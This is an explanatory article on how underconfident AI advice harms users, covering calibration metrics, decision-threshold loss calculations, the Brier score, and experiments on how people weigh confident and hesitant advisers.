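# What users lose when AI advice is underconfident

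## What underconfident advice is and how it can cost the user

AI advice usually comes with some signal of how likely it is to be right, which may be a percentage, a label such as "low confidence", or just the wording. Advice is underconfident when that signal is too low for how often the advice turns out to be correct. This can hurt users even when the advice is good, because people give less weight to advice that sounds doubtful. Overconfident advice, where the signal is too high, also does harm.

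A medical question shows how the loss comes about. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, put yes-or-no questions to people recruited online and showed most of them answers from a fictional search engine of the ChatGPT type. One question asked whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. The engine's answer was no, which is correct, since the same virus causes both. Some participants read that answer plainly. Others read the same explanation with the same links, but with the opening "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". Anyone who turned the hedged answer down ended up wrong, because "yes" was the only other choice. Ten of the 186 participants who saw hedges in the experiment said that doubt was why they had disagreed with the engine; one wrote that it was "because of the uncertainty of the answers provided by AI". On the four questions that the engine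 got right, participants in one group chose correctly 83% of the time when an impersonal hedge opened the answer and 95% when it didn't. (On the four that it got wrong, the same hedge helped them by slightly more than that.)

### Confidence across many answers

An adviser's stated confidence is the probability it gives, in numbers, labels or words, that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the adviser is right. When they match, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Measuring calibration requires a batch of answers, such as 100 answers that an adviser gave with 60% confidence and someone later checked.

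| Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | Gap | The adviser is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85 | 25 points too low | underconfident |
| 60% | 60 | none | calibrated |
| 60% | 35 | 25 points too high | overconfident |

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, built underconfident, well-calibrated and overconfident versions of an AI adviser for a task in which people identify cities from photographs. Every version was right 70% of the time. They differed only in the average confidence they displayed, which was 60%, 70% or 80%.

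Averages can hide a good deal, though. If an adviser gives 60% to fifty answers of which 40 are right, and 80% to another fifty of which 30 are right, average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, and neither label is any use. Researchers therefore often sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, set out a widely used summary of such comparisons, the expected calibration error:

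$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $acc$ is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and $conf$ is the bin's average stated confidence. The absolute value removes the sign, so the score alone can't distinguish an underconfident system from an overconfident one. For example, the top and bottom rows of the table both have an expected calibration error of 0.25.

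Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The adviser in the top row has none, because it gives every answer the same 60%. Another adviser might give 70% to fifty answers, of which 49 are right, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 36 are right. This adviser is just as underconfident, with 85 right at an average confidence of 60%. But a user who has its record can read 70% as "almost certainly" and 50% as "about three times in four". Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, varied average confidence and discrimination independently in a set of artificial advisers. One matched the participant's accuracy, but its average confidence was set 20% lower. Another matched the participant's accuracy and average confidence, but its confidence had almost no correlation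 with being right.

### Why one hesitant correct answer proves little

The shingles answer was correct and hedged, but that alone doesn't show that the adviser is underconfident. Ma and colleagues use the word in roughly that sense, since their scheme for classifying a person's individual predictions labels any correct prediction made with low confidence "under-confident". The label is harmless as shorthand for a mismatch in a single case, but it is a poor test of an adviser. Take the calibrated adviser in the middle row, and suppose that 60% counts as low confidence. The label would count all sixty of its right answers as faults, although the adviser was right exactly as often as its stated confidence implied. To avoid the label, it would have to raise its confidence on the sixty right answers but not on the forty wrong ones. That would require better discrimination between right and wrong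 answers, which the adviser can't gain by using a firmer tone.

The larger the gap between an adviser's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, the fewer answers it takes to show that the adviser is underconfident. A calibrated adviser who gives 60% confidence on each of ten unrelated questions will get eight or more right by luck about one time in six. With 100 such questions, the same adviser would get 85 or more right less than once in a million tries.

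In the shingles experiment, Kim and colleagues chose the questions so that the engine got exactly half of them right, and they added hedges to a random half of the answers. The hedged answers were right only about half the time, so "I'm not sure" described them fairly. The plain answers were wrong just as often and sounded too sure. The case shows that a hedge can lead someone to drop a correct answer, which is how underconfidence would do harm, but it isn't an example of an underconfident adviser.

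### Low probabilities, hedges and refusals

A low probability such as 30% is accurate if the things it is given to happen 30% of the time, and an adviser can state it without hesitation. In a yes-or-no forecast, underconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 50%, so a forecaster who gives 30% to events that happen 10% of the time is underconfident, even though 30% is too high.

A hedge is wording that signals doubt about an answer, but the reader has to guess how much. Kim and colleagues asked participants why the engine had expressed uncertainty. Most thought it had been unable to answer properly, some thought the question was hard, and one thought the hedge was there "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". A reader who takes a hedge for a legal disclaimer will presumably discount the answer less than one who takes it for a failed search. A hedge can even accompany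 a high probability, as in "I'm not sure, but I'd put it at 90%".

Underconfidence can also cause an AI to refuse to answer, which leaves the user with no advice to discount. The user then relies on their own judgement and whatever they make of the refusal. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) calls refusal "abstention" and points out that existing theories of advice-taking assume there is always a recommendation to weigh. If designers let a system answer only when its confidence reaches 70%, the adviser in the top row of the table withholds all 100 answers, 85 of which are correct.

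### Measuring how far people follow advice

Much of the experimental evidence on advice comes from a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The participant then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. The first answer is what makes the design useful, because it records what the person would have said alone. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from such experiments, all of which used some version of this measure:

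$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Say the person's own estimate is 100, the advice is 200 and the final answer is 130. The weight on the advice is (130 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rational weight, because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than one. But 0.5 is right only if the adviser is about as good as the judge. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a more general rule, in which the weight is *r* / (1 + *r*) if the person believes the advice is *r* times as precise as their own estimate. Precision here is one over the variance of the errors. Under this rule,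 a weight of 0.3 gives an *r* of about 0.43, so the person has treated the advice as less than half as precise as their own estimate. If the advice is more precise than that, they are discounting it, which means giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants.

Discounting advice does more harm when the adviser is better. If the judge's and adviser's errors are independent and unbiased, and the two are equally precise, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 leaves the average squared error of the final estimate 16% above the lowest achievable. If the adviser is twice as precise, the best weight is two thirds, and keeping it at 0.3 leaves the error 60% above the lowest achievable. Zonca and colleagues found that people were furthest from the best use of advice when the adviser was better. Understated confidence could make this worse by making the advice seem less precise. Descriptions of the adviser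 can shift the weight people give to advice, which in the pooled data was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

The measure can be misleading when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 100, the advice 102 and the final answer 105, the weight is 2.5, mostly because the first two numbers are so close. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. When the answer is a choice between options, there is no distance to measure, so experimenters count how often participants switch answers. In the photograph task of Li and colleagues, for example, participants picked a city, saw the AI's pick with its percentage, and picked again.

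Some studies don't ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Kim and colleagues skipped this step because they had chosen questions that they didn't expect people to be able to answer unaided. They recorded how often the final answer agreed with the engine's. Agreement is weaker evidence of influence, since participants who never saw the engine's answers but could search the web still matched them 58% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also objects that agreement alone doesn't show whether the person was right beforehand or what the advice changed.

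### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad

Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and over-reliance is accepting wrong advice. Both terms describe people's behavior rather than their feelings about the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that someone may follow a system for reasons other than trust, such as to save time. Older research on automation calls under-reliance disuse and over-reliance misuse.

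Rates of under-reliance and over-reliance need to be compared carefully because they are shares of different groups of cases, which can differ a lot in size. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, measures under-reliance as a share of the occasions when the AI could have helped, and over-reliance as a share of the occasions when the humans started out correct. If a user is right on 60% of questions and an AI is right on 85%, and their errors are unrelated, then in 100 questions there will be about 34 where only the AI is right and 9 where only the user is. If the AI is right half the time, the figures are 20 and 30, so users have more to lose by ignoring a more accurate AI.

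Users can reject correct advice even when its stated confidence is accurate. A user who gets 75% of yes-or-no questions right on her own should keep her own answers when she sees advice accurately marked 60%, although she will sometimes reject correct advice by doing so. The user loss is only how much worse her decision is, in expectation, than the one she would make if she knew the accurate probability. Suppose the advice marked 60% is really right 85% of the time. She keeps her own answers and gets 75 out of 100 right, ten fewer than if she had followed the advice. If instead the advice is marked 85% but is right 60% of the time, she follows it and gets 60 right instead of 75, a loss of fifteen. Had the label in the first case read 80%, she would have followed the advice and lost nothing. Understatement hurts her only when it changes what she does, and the point at which that happens shifts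 if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

This arithmetic can favour either side, depending on the numbers used. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance should be a central concern of language-model research, and they can point to vivid examples, such as a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Ignoring a correct answer seldom leaves a record like that, so its absence from lists of AI incidents is poor evidence that it is rare. Experiments, clinical studies and forecasting records have to establish how much accuracy users lose because advisers understate their confidence, and how that compares with the harm from advisers who overstate it.

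## Calculating the loss when the two kinds of error cost different amounts

A user who gets 75% of questions right on her own can decide whether to follow an AI by comparing that figure with the AI's stated confidence, as long as all wrong answers are equally bad for her. Often one kind of error is worse than the other. Referring a healthy patient to a specialist wastes an appointment, while failing to refer a sick one may be fatal, so a doctor may sensibly refer a patient whose probability of being sick is far below 50%. The user's loss from an AI's misstated confidence depends on the probability at which she would switch from one decision to the other.

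### The decision threshold

Suppose the user can either act or not act, and acting is right if some event is true (the patient has the disease, say). Let $p$ be the probability of the event, $C_a$ the cost of acting needlessly and $C_o$ the cost of failing to act. The right choice costs nothing. Then the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,C_a$, the expected cost of not acting is $p\,C_o$, and the two are equal when $p$ is

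$$t = \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_o}$$

The decision threshold, $t$, is the probability above which acting costs less on average than not acting. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out. Unneeded academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worth offering once the probability of dropping out passes 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the two mistakes cost the same, $t$ is 50%.

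The calculation sets the cost of the right choice to zero, even though referring an ill patient costs money, because only differences in cost matter. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) starts from four costs, one for each combination of treatment and disease, and measures each mistake against the right choice for the same patient. The cost of a missed disease is then the cost of leaving a sick patient untreated minus the cost of treating that patient.

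The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a threshold how much worse one error is than the other. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Her threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so she regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* cites a suggested threshold of 7.5% for prescribing statins, which implies a ratio of about 12 to 1. Thresholds above 50% are for actions that do serious harm when they are unnecessary.

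Two people can hear the same probability and rightly do different things. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, young cancer patients have more to gain from aggressive surgery, so their threshold for having it might be a 10% risk of progression, compared with 20% for older patients. At a risk of 15%, only the younger patient would have the operation.

### When misstated confidence costs something

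Now let the AI state a probability $q$ when the true one is $p$. "True" here means the share of cases given that stated figure in which the event occurs. The user is fully rational, has no other information and takes $q$ at face value, so she acts if $q$ is at least $t$. The expected cost of acting minus that of not acting works out at $(C_a + C_o)(t - p)$, so choosing the wrong option loses her

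$$\text{user loss} = (C_a + C_o)\,|p - t|$$

if $p$ and $q$ fall on opposite sides of $t$, and nothing if they fall on the same side.

If a missed case of a disease costs 9 and a needless referral costs 1, referral is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. Suppose an AI tells 1,000 patients that their risk is 15%, but only 30 of them (3%) have the disease. Acting on the 15% figure means referring everyone, which produces 970 needless referrals at a cost of 970. Referring no one would miss 30 cases, at a cost of 270. The misstated risk therefore adds 700 to the cost, or 0.70 per patient.

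Now suppose a needless operation does 4 units of harm and omitting a needed one does 1, so surgery is worthwhile only if the probability that the patient needs it is above 80%. The AI tells 1,000 patients that this probability is 70%, when it is really 90%. None of them has the operation, and the 900 who needed it suffer 1 unit of harm each. Operating on everyone would have done 400 units of harm, all from the 100 needless operations. The loss is therefore 500 units, or 0.50 per patient.

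In both cases the AI was underconfident, because it stated a probability too close to 50%. This led to too much action in the disease case and too little in the operation case. The table also includes two overconfident statements and one harmless understatement.

| Decision | Threshold | True | Stated | The AI is | Result | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 10% | 3% | 15% | underconfident | needless referral | 0.70 |
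| Referral | 10% | 3% | 9% | underconfident | no change | 0 |
| Referral | 10% | 40% | 4% | overconfident | omitted referral | 3.00 |
| Surgery | 80% | 90% | 70% | underconfident | omitted surgery | 0.50 |
| Surgery | 80% | 70% | 90% | overconfident | needless surgery | 0.50 |

Vickers and colleagues use the example of a 40% risk misstated as 4% to show how a model can rank patients well and still do harm.

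Once the stated probability has crossed the threshold, moving it further doesn't change the loss. The patients with a 3% risk would lose the same 0.70 if the AI had said 50%. The size of the loss depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) finds the same condition for a system that decides which AI answers to send for human review, where an inaccurate probability adds cost only if it implies a different action than the true probability does.

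The formula assumes that the user hasn't seen enough of the AI's record to correct its figures herself.

### Which mistake underconfidence leads to

In both underconfident cases that did harm, the user made the cheaper of the two mistakes. For a user with no view of her own, this always happens. If the threshold is below 50%, failing to act is the dearer mistake, and a probability that moves towards 50% can cross the threshold only upwards, which leads to needless action. If the threshold is above 50%, needless action is dearer and the probability can cross only downwards, which leads to an omission. Overconfidence pushes the other way, towards the dearer mistake. (All this assumes that the true and stated probabilities are on the same side of 50%.)

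Underconfidence can therefore lose this user at most the cost of the less costly mistake, which is 1 in both examples. Overconfidence can lose her at most half the difference between the two costs, which is 4 for the referral and 1.5 for the surgery. The maximum loss is larger for overconfidence when one mistake costs more than three times as much as the other, and larger for underconfidence when the costs are closer together. When the costs are equal, neither can cause her any loss. These limits apply to a single decision, and over many decisions a small, frequent loss can add up to more than a large, rare one.

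*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) calculates how the harm from miscalibration varies with the threshold across a whole population. It uses a hypothetical model that predicts a disease 20% of patients have, and shifts all the predicted risks up or down by the same amount on a log-odds scale, which leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Most of the true risks are well below 50%, so the upward shift makes the model underconfident about most patients. At a threshold of 5%, the upward shift did as much harm as missing about one more case per 1,000 patients, and the downward shift as much as missing about eleven. At a threshold of 20%, the figures were 29 and 30. The upward shift therefore did roughly 25 times as much harm at the 20% threshold as at the 5% threshold.

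An adviser who raises a 3% risk to 15% because a missed disease is so much worse than a needless referral counts the stakes twice, since the user's threshold of 10% already allows for them. As Tammet and colleagues point out, the true probability gives the lowest expected cost at every threshold, so an adviser who doesn't know the user's costs has no reason to state anything else. Yamin and colleagues found that six small language models changed their stated probability of an event when the same case was described again with costs attached. The models also often chose actions that didn't follow from their stated probabilities. Training them on worked decisions reduced both faults.

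### Users with a view of their own

Most people who ask for advice already have some opinion. Combining that opinion with the advice is easiest in odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1. Tammet and colleagues give three conditions for correctly multiplying the user's odds by the adviser's: both probabilities must be calibrated, both must start from even odds before any evidence, and the user's evidence must be independent of the adviser's, given the true answer.

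Suppose a user thinks an event is 40% likely, or odds of 2/3. If the AI says 80%, the combined odds are 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, or 73%. If it says 60%, they are 2/3 × 3/2 = 1, or 50%. Suppose also that acting needlessly causes a loss of 3 and failing to act when needed causes a loss of 2, so the threshold for acting, $t$, is 60%. The user then acts if the AI says 80% but not if it says 60%. If 80% was the accurate figure, the understatement raises her expected loss by 5 × (0.727 − 0.6), or about 0.64.

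Because of her own doubt, the AI must express more confidence before she will act. To reach 60% overall, she needs it to say at least 69%, so a statement of 70% would have done no harm. A colleague who started at 60% would act on anything from 50% up, so hearing 60% wouldn't hurt them. Another who started at 25% wouldn't act even on 80%, so hearing 60% instead wouldn't hurt them either.

When users already have a view, underconfidence can also cause the more serious mistake, a missed case. For the disease with the 10% threshold, suppose a doctor's own examination has lowered her estimate from 50% to 2%. An AI with separate evidence gives a probability of 80% when it should give 95%. The accurate figure would have raised her estimate to 28%, and she would have referred the patient. The understated figure raises it to only about 7.5%, so she doesn't, and the expected loss is 1.8, which is above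 the limit of 1 for a user with no view.

Few diseases start from even odds, and if the doctor and the AI have both already allowed for how common the disease is, multiplying their odds counts that twice. Dividing the product once by the starting odds corrects this. For example, 10% of patients have a certain disease, and the doctor puts one patient's risk at 20% while the AI puts it at 30%. Multiplying their odds gives a risk of just under 10%, although both have found evidence that the patient's risk is above average. Dividing by the starting odds of 1 to 9 gives 49%.

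Independence is harder to secure. A doctor and an AI who have both read the same scan and both say 80% should stay at 80%, but multiplying their odds would take them to 94%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, and shows that an informative AI can leave them worse off than no AI. Understated confidence could even help them. If the AI said 67%, the doctor who multiplies would arrive at 89%, which is still too high but nearer to 80%. The two errors happen to partly cancel here, but an adviser couldn't count on that without knowing how much evidence the doctor and the AI share.

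### Averaging the loss over all thresholds

An AI with millions of users can't know every user's costs. One way to judge its probabilities anyway is to average the loss over all possible thresholds. To make the thresholds comparable, set the cost of acting needlessly to $t$ and the cost of failing to act to $1-t$. The two costs then add up to 1, and the threshold is still $t$. The loss at each threshold between $p$ and $q$ becomes $|p-t|$, and at every other threshold it is zero. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally, the average loss when $q$ is below $p$ is

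$$\int_q^p (p-t)\,dt = \frac{(p-q)^2}{2}$$

The result is the same when $q$ is above $p$, so the average user loss is half the squared gap between the true and stated probabilities. Doubling the gap quadruples the loss, because twice as many thresholds fall inside the gap and the true probability is on average twice as far from them. Understating a probability causes the same average loss as overstating it by the same amount.

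This connects user loss to the Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over forecasts. When the true probability is $p$, the expected score for stating $q$ is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even if the AI gave the true probability. The second is the penalty for misstating that probability, and is twice the average user loss. If the true probability is 90% and the AI gives 70%, the expected Brier score is 0.13 instead of 0.09. The extra 0.04 corresponds to an average user loss of 0.02.

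Researchers have known about the link between the Brier score and error costs since the 1960s, but papers differ over the factor of two. Zhu and colleagues include the half. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, omit it from their stated result but include it in the appendix proof. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) doubles the loss at each threshold, so the area under the plotted curve equals the Brier score. The plot also shows the thresholds at which poor calibration does the most harm.

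Not every score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, which penalises an adviser by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, as Tammet and colleagues explain. This makes it harsher on extreme overconfidence. When the true probability is 90%, saying 99% adds almost four times as much to the expected penalty as saying 80%, although the two misstatements are about the same size. Someone whose users face decisions where one kind of error is much worse than the other might reasonably prefer this score.

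Assel and colleagues object that the Brier score can favor the wrong model when the likely thresholds are all low. In their example, the model that understated risk had the better score, although the model that overstated it did less harm at thresholds of 5% and 10%. Flores and colleagues accept the point and propose averaging only over thresholds that people might plausibly use. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues consider any threshold above 20% unreasonable, so the range here is 5% to 20%. Averaged over all thresholds, the loss is 0.0072 from stating 15% when the true risk is 3%, and 0.02 from stating 70% when the true risk is 90%. Averaged over the biopsy range, the first loss rises to about 0.047 and the second falls to zero, because a patient told 70% has the biopsy, as would one told 90%.

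Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with breast cancer data. Guidelines for preventive treatment with tamoxifen set different risk thresholds, from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had a much worse Brier score than the standard version (0.042 against 0.026), but across that range its average loss was the lowest of all the models. The equal-weight average is useful when nothing is known about the users, but it can lead to choosing the wrong system when we know how much each kind of error is likely to harm them.

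### What the calculation leaves out

The rational user in these examples gives advice the correct weight, but real people typically give it less. Suppose the user at 40% halves the AI's log-odds, so that she treats an accurate 80% as if it were 67%. She arrives at 57%, below her threshold of 60%, and doesn't act even though the AI stated its confidence correctly. An AI that exaggerated its confidence could raise her estimate above the threshold, but it would mislead anyone who took that confidence at face value. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites evidence that acceptance depends on both the AI's reported confidence and the person's confidence in their own answer, and that it varies between people.

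The calculation also leaves out time. Wolczynski and colleagues stress that experts spend considerable time reconciling advice that contradicts their judgement. When users can check an answer before deciding, misstated confidence can cause a loss even if the stated and true figures fall on the same side of the threshold. Suppose either mistake carries a loss of 1 and a check that settles the question carries a loss of 0.2. A user who hears 70% expects to lose 0.3 by acting without checking, so she checks. If the true figure was 90%, acting without checking would have lost her only 0.1 on average, so the underconfident figure leads her to lose an extra 0.1. An overconfident AI that said 90% when the true figure was 70% would also lose her an extra 0.1 on average, because she would skip a check worth making.

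Finally, the calculation treats each decision separately, whereas people remember how earlier advice turned out. Wolczynski and colleagues report that some AI tools for radiologists fell out of use after they slowed decisions or made them worse. A user who gives up on an AI loses all its later advice, including the answers it would have stated with the right confidence. Users could give up because the AI sounds too unsure to be worth consulting, or because it was confident and wrong.

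## Experiments with human advisers who sound sure or unsure

Psychologists have studied how people react to hesitant advisers and to confident ones who turn out to be wrong, mostly by inventing advisers and setting how confident they claim to be. Very few of these experiments include an underconfident adviser. Most compare a calibrated adviser with an overconfident one, so they provide more evidence on whether exaggerating confidence benefits an adviser than on the harm of understating it.

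### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other made the same call on every stock but with about 15 points more confidence, saying 80% instead of 65%, for example. Both were right on 18 stocks out of 24. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and two thirds said they would rather hire that one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The third experiment showed that confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought an adviser had made.

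Price and Stone called the rule behind these choices the confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. But the students may also have been comparing each forecast with what happened. Suppose the calibrated adviser says 75% for every stock and the overconfident one says 90%. Both are right on 18 of the 24 stocks, and on those the overconfident adviser is closer to the outcome. Across all 24, the overconfident forecasts miss by an average of 30 points and the calibrated ones by 37.5, so a student who compares average misses will wrongly pick the overconfident adviser. The Brier score squares each miss, which gives more weight to the six wrong forecasts, and it puts the calibrated adviser ahead (0.19 against 0.21, where lower is better).

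An adviser who said 60% for every stock would look even worse when judged by the distance between forecast and outcome, with an average miss of 45 points. But Price and Stone did not test such an adviser. They showed that people preferred overconfident advice to calibrated advice, and it is only a guess that people would like underconfident advice even less.

The preference needn't have led the students to worse purchases, either. Anyone who bought every stock that was more likely than not to rise would have bought the same stocks with either adviser. But for someone who buys only stocks with, say, more than a 70% chance of rising, the exaggeration would make a stock with a 65% chance look worth buying.

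### Confidence that people can check

Witness experiments seem to show the opposite. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Participants believed the witness who had been well calibrated, meaning that their confidence had matched their accuracy. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choice. On this account, people assume that a confident speaker has grounds for confidence until they see evidence about whether that is true.

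*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie, found that a mistake hurts a witness's credibility more when the witness was sure of it. The Psychologist describes a case with two witnesses to an accident, one confident and one unconfident. People at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

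In these papers, a well-calibrated witness is confident when right and unsure when wrong, which is closer to discrimination than to a match between average confidence and accuracy. The papers also focus on overconfident witnesses. Witnesses who are right but hesitant got little attention until Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied confidence and accuracy separately in *Cheap talk and credibility*.

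Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, spreading their probability over ten-pound bands. They then heard from an adviser who they were told had seen the whole body. Confident advisers claimed 95% confidence on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For five photographs in a row, accurate advisers named the correct band and inaccurate advisers missed it by two to four bands. A calibrated adviser who claims 30% confidence would get all five right about once in 400 tries, so the accurate, unconfident adviser was clearly underconfident.

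In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those photographs. They rated an accurate adviser slightly lower when the adviser was unconfident (3.67 out of 5, against 4.00 when confident). They rated an inaccurate adviser much lower when the adviser was confident (2.23, against 2.84 when unconfident). How much people relied on the advice depended on its accuracy (0.85 for accurate advisers and 0.50 for inaccurate ones over the first five photographs), and confidence had no significant effect.

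The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how the adviser had done. Some got this feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser | People | Weight on confident advice | Weight on unconfident advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 120 | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
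| For sale | 126 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 131 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, underconfidence did not measurably harm the accurate adviser's ratings, which were 4.27 for the unconfident version and 4.41 for the confident one. Without feedback, people couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence determined how much the advice influenced them. Underconfidence should do the most harm without feedback, since users have no other way to judge the advice.

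When participants could buy feedback, having an unconfident adviser made them more likely to do so. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% with a confident one. Buyers gave both kinds of adviser about the same weight (0.68 and 0.67), while non-buyers gave the unconfident adviser 0.42 and the confident one 0.83. Participants chose whether to buy, so buying feedback may not have caused the difference. Still, the results suggest that some users of an underconfident adviser will pay to check good advice, while others will discount it without checking.

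Sah and colleagues conclude that people judge advisers by their record when the record is free and clear, and by their confidence when it isn't. That reconciles most of the findings, but Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they saw how each stock turned out. Sah and colleagues offer several reasons: the students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, the two advisers were right equally often, and the gap in confidence between them was small. To detect overconfidence in an adviser who says 90%, a student would have had to notice that 18 calls were correct when about 22 should have been, which is much harder than noticing that someone 95% sure has been wrong five times in a row. So feedback alone is not enough if the miscalibration is moderate, as it would be for an AI that says 70% and is right 85% of the time. Zonca and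 colleagues likewise found that, even with feedback after every answer, people gave more weight to artificial advisers with higher average confidence, whatever their accuracy.

Some people distrust high confidence even when they don't know an adviser's track record. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures reflectiveness with short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Less reflective participants took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective ones tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless certainty made sense in the situation. Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert when their confidence varied, and could seem more expert with lower average confidence if they varied it more. An underconfident adviser may therefore lose less credibility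 if its confidence still varies from one answer to the next.

### Doubt about oneself and uncertainty about the event

People react differently to uncertain advice depending on how the adviser expresses the uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, most of whom predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. The advice came from well-calibrated betting markets, so it was always good. The experimenters separately varied how sure the adviser sounded and how certain the forecast was.

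Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives the wording used in the experiments. A plain forecast was "The Chicago Cubs will win this game". The experimenters made the adviser sound unsure by putting "I am not sure, but I think that" in front of it. They made the forecast itself uncertain by giving the Cubs a 57 percent chance of winning, saying they were "more likely" to win, or predicting a range such as 197 to 217 points.

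Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how competent, knowledgeable and trustworthy the adviser seemed. Advisers who said they were not sure got lower ratings. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post, quotes results showing that ranges and "more likely" did not lower ratings, and that a stated chance of 57% earned better ratings than the flat prediction. Participants were also no less likely to follow the uncertain forecasts. When they had to choose between two advisers, 82.4% chose the second if the first gave a flat prediction and the second gave an approximate chance. When the first gave the approximate chance and the second gave the flat prediction, 16.2% chose the second.

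A common interpretation is that people penalise advisers for doubting themselves but accept uncertainty about the event. Psychologists call the first kind epistemic and the second aleatory. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a juror who doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty, and aleatory uncertainty with a woman waiting for bingo numbers to be drawn at random. Lohre (2020), in a conference poster, suggests that whether people can admit uncertainty without losing credibility may depend on which kind it is. This makes sense for a listener deciding whom to consult, because someone better informed might do better than an adviser who says "I'm not sure", whereas a 57% chance may be the most that anyone could know about a baseball game.

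Whether a wording is about the game or the speaker doesn't fully explain the ratings. Participants rated "The Cubs will probably win" below the flat prediction, although both are about the game. They rated forecasts of the form "I am 57% confident that" the same as flat ones, even though that wording is about the speaker. Vagueness doesn't explain the penalty for "probably", since "more likely" is just as vague and carried none. People may hear "probably" as the speaker hedging, but these results don't settle whether they do.

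The distinction is also harder to apply outside sport. Whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles is a settled fact, so any uncertainty in the answer is the adviser's own. Stating that uncertainty as a number might still sound better than the kind of first-person hedge language models use, such as "I'm not sure", but a study of baseball forecasts can't establish that.

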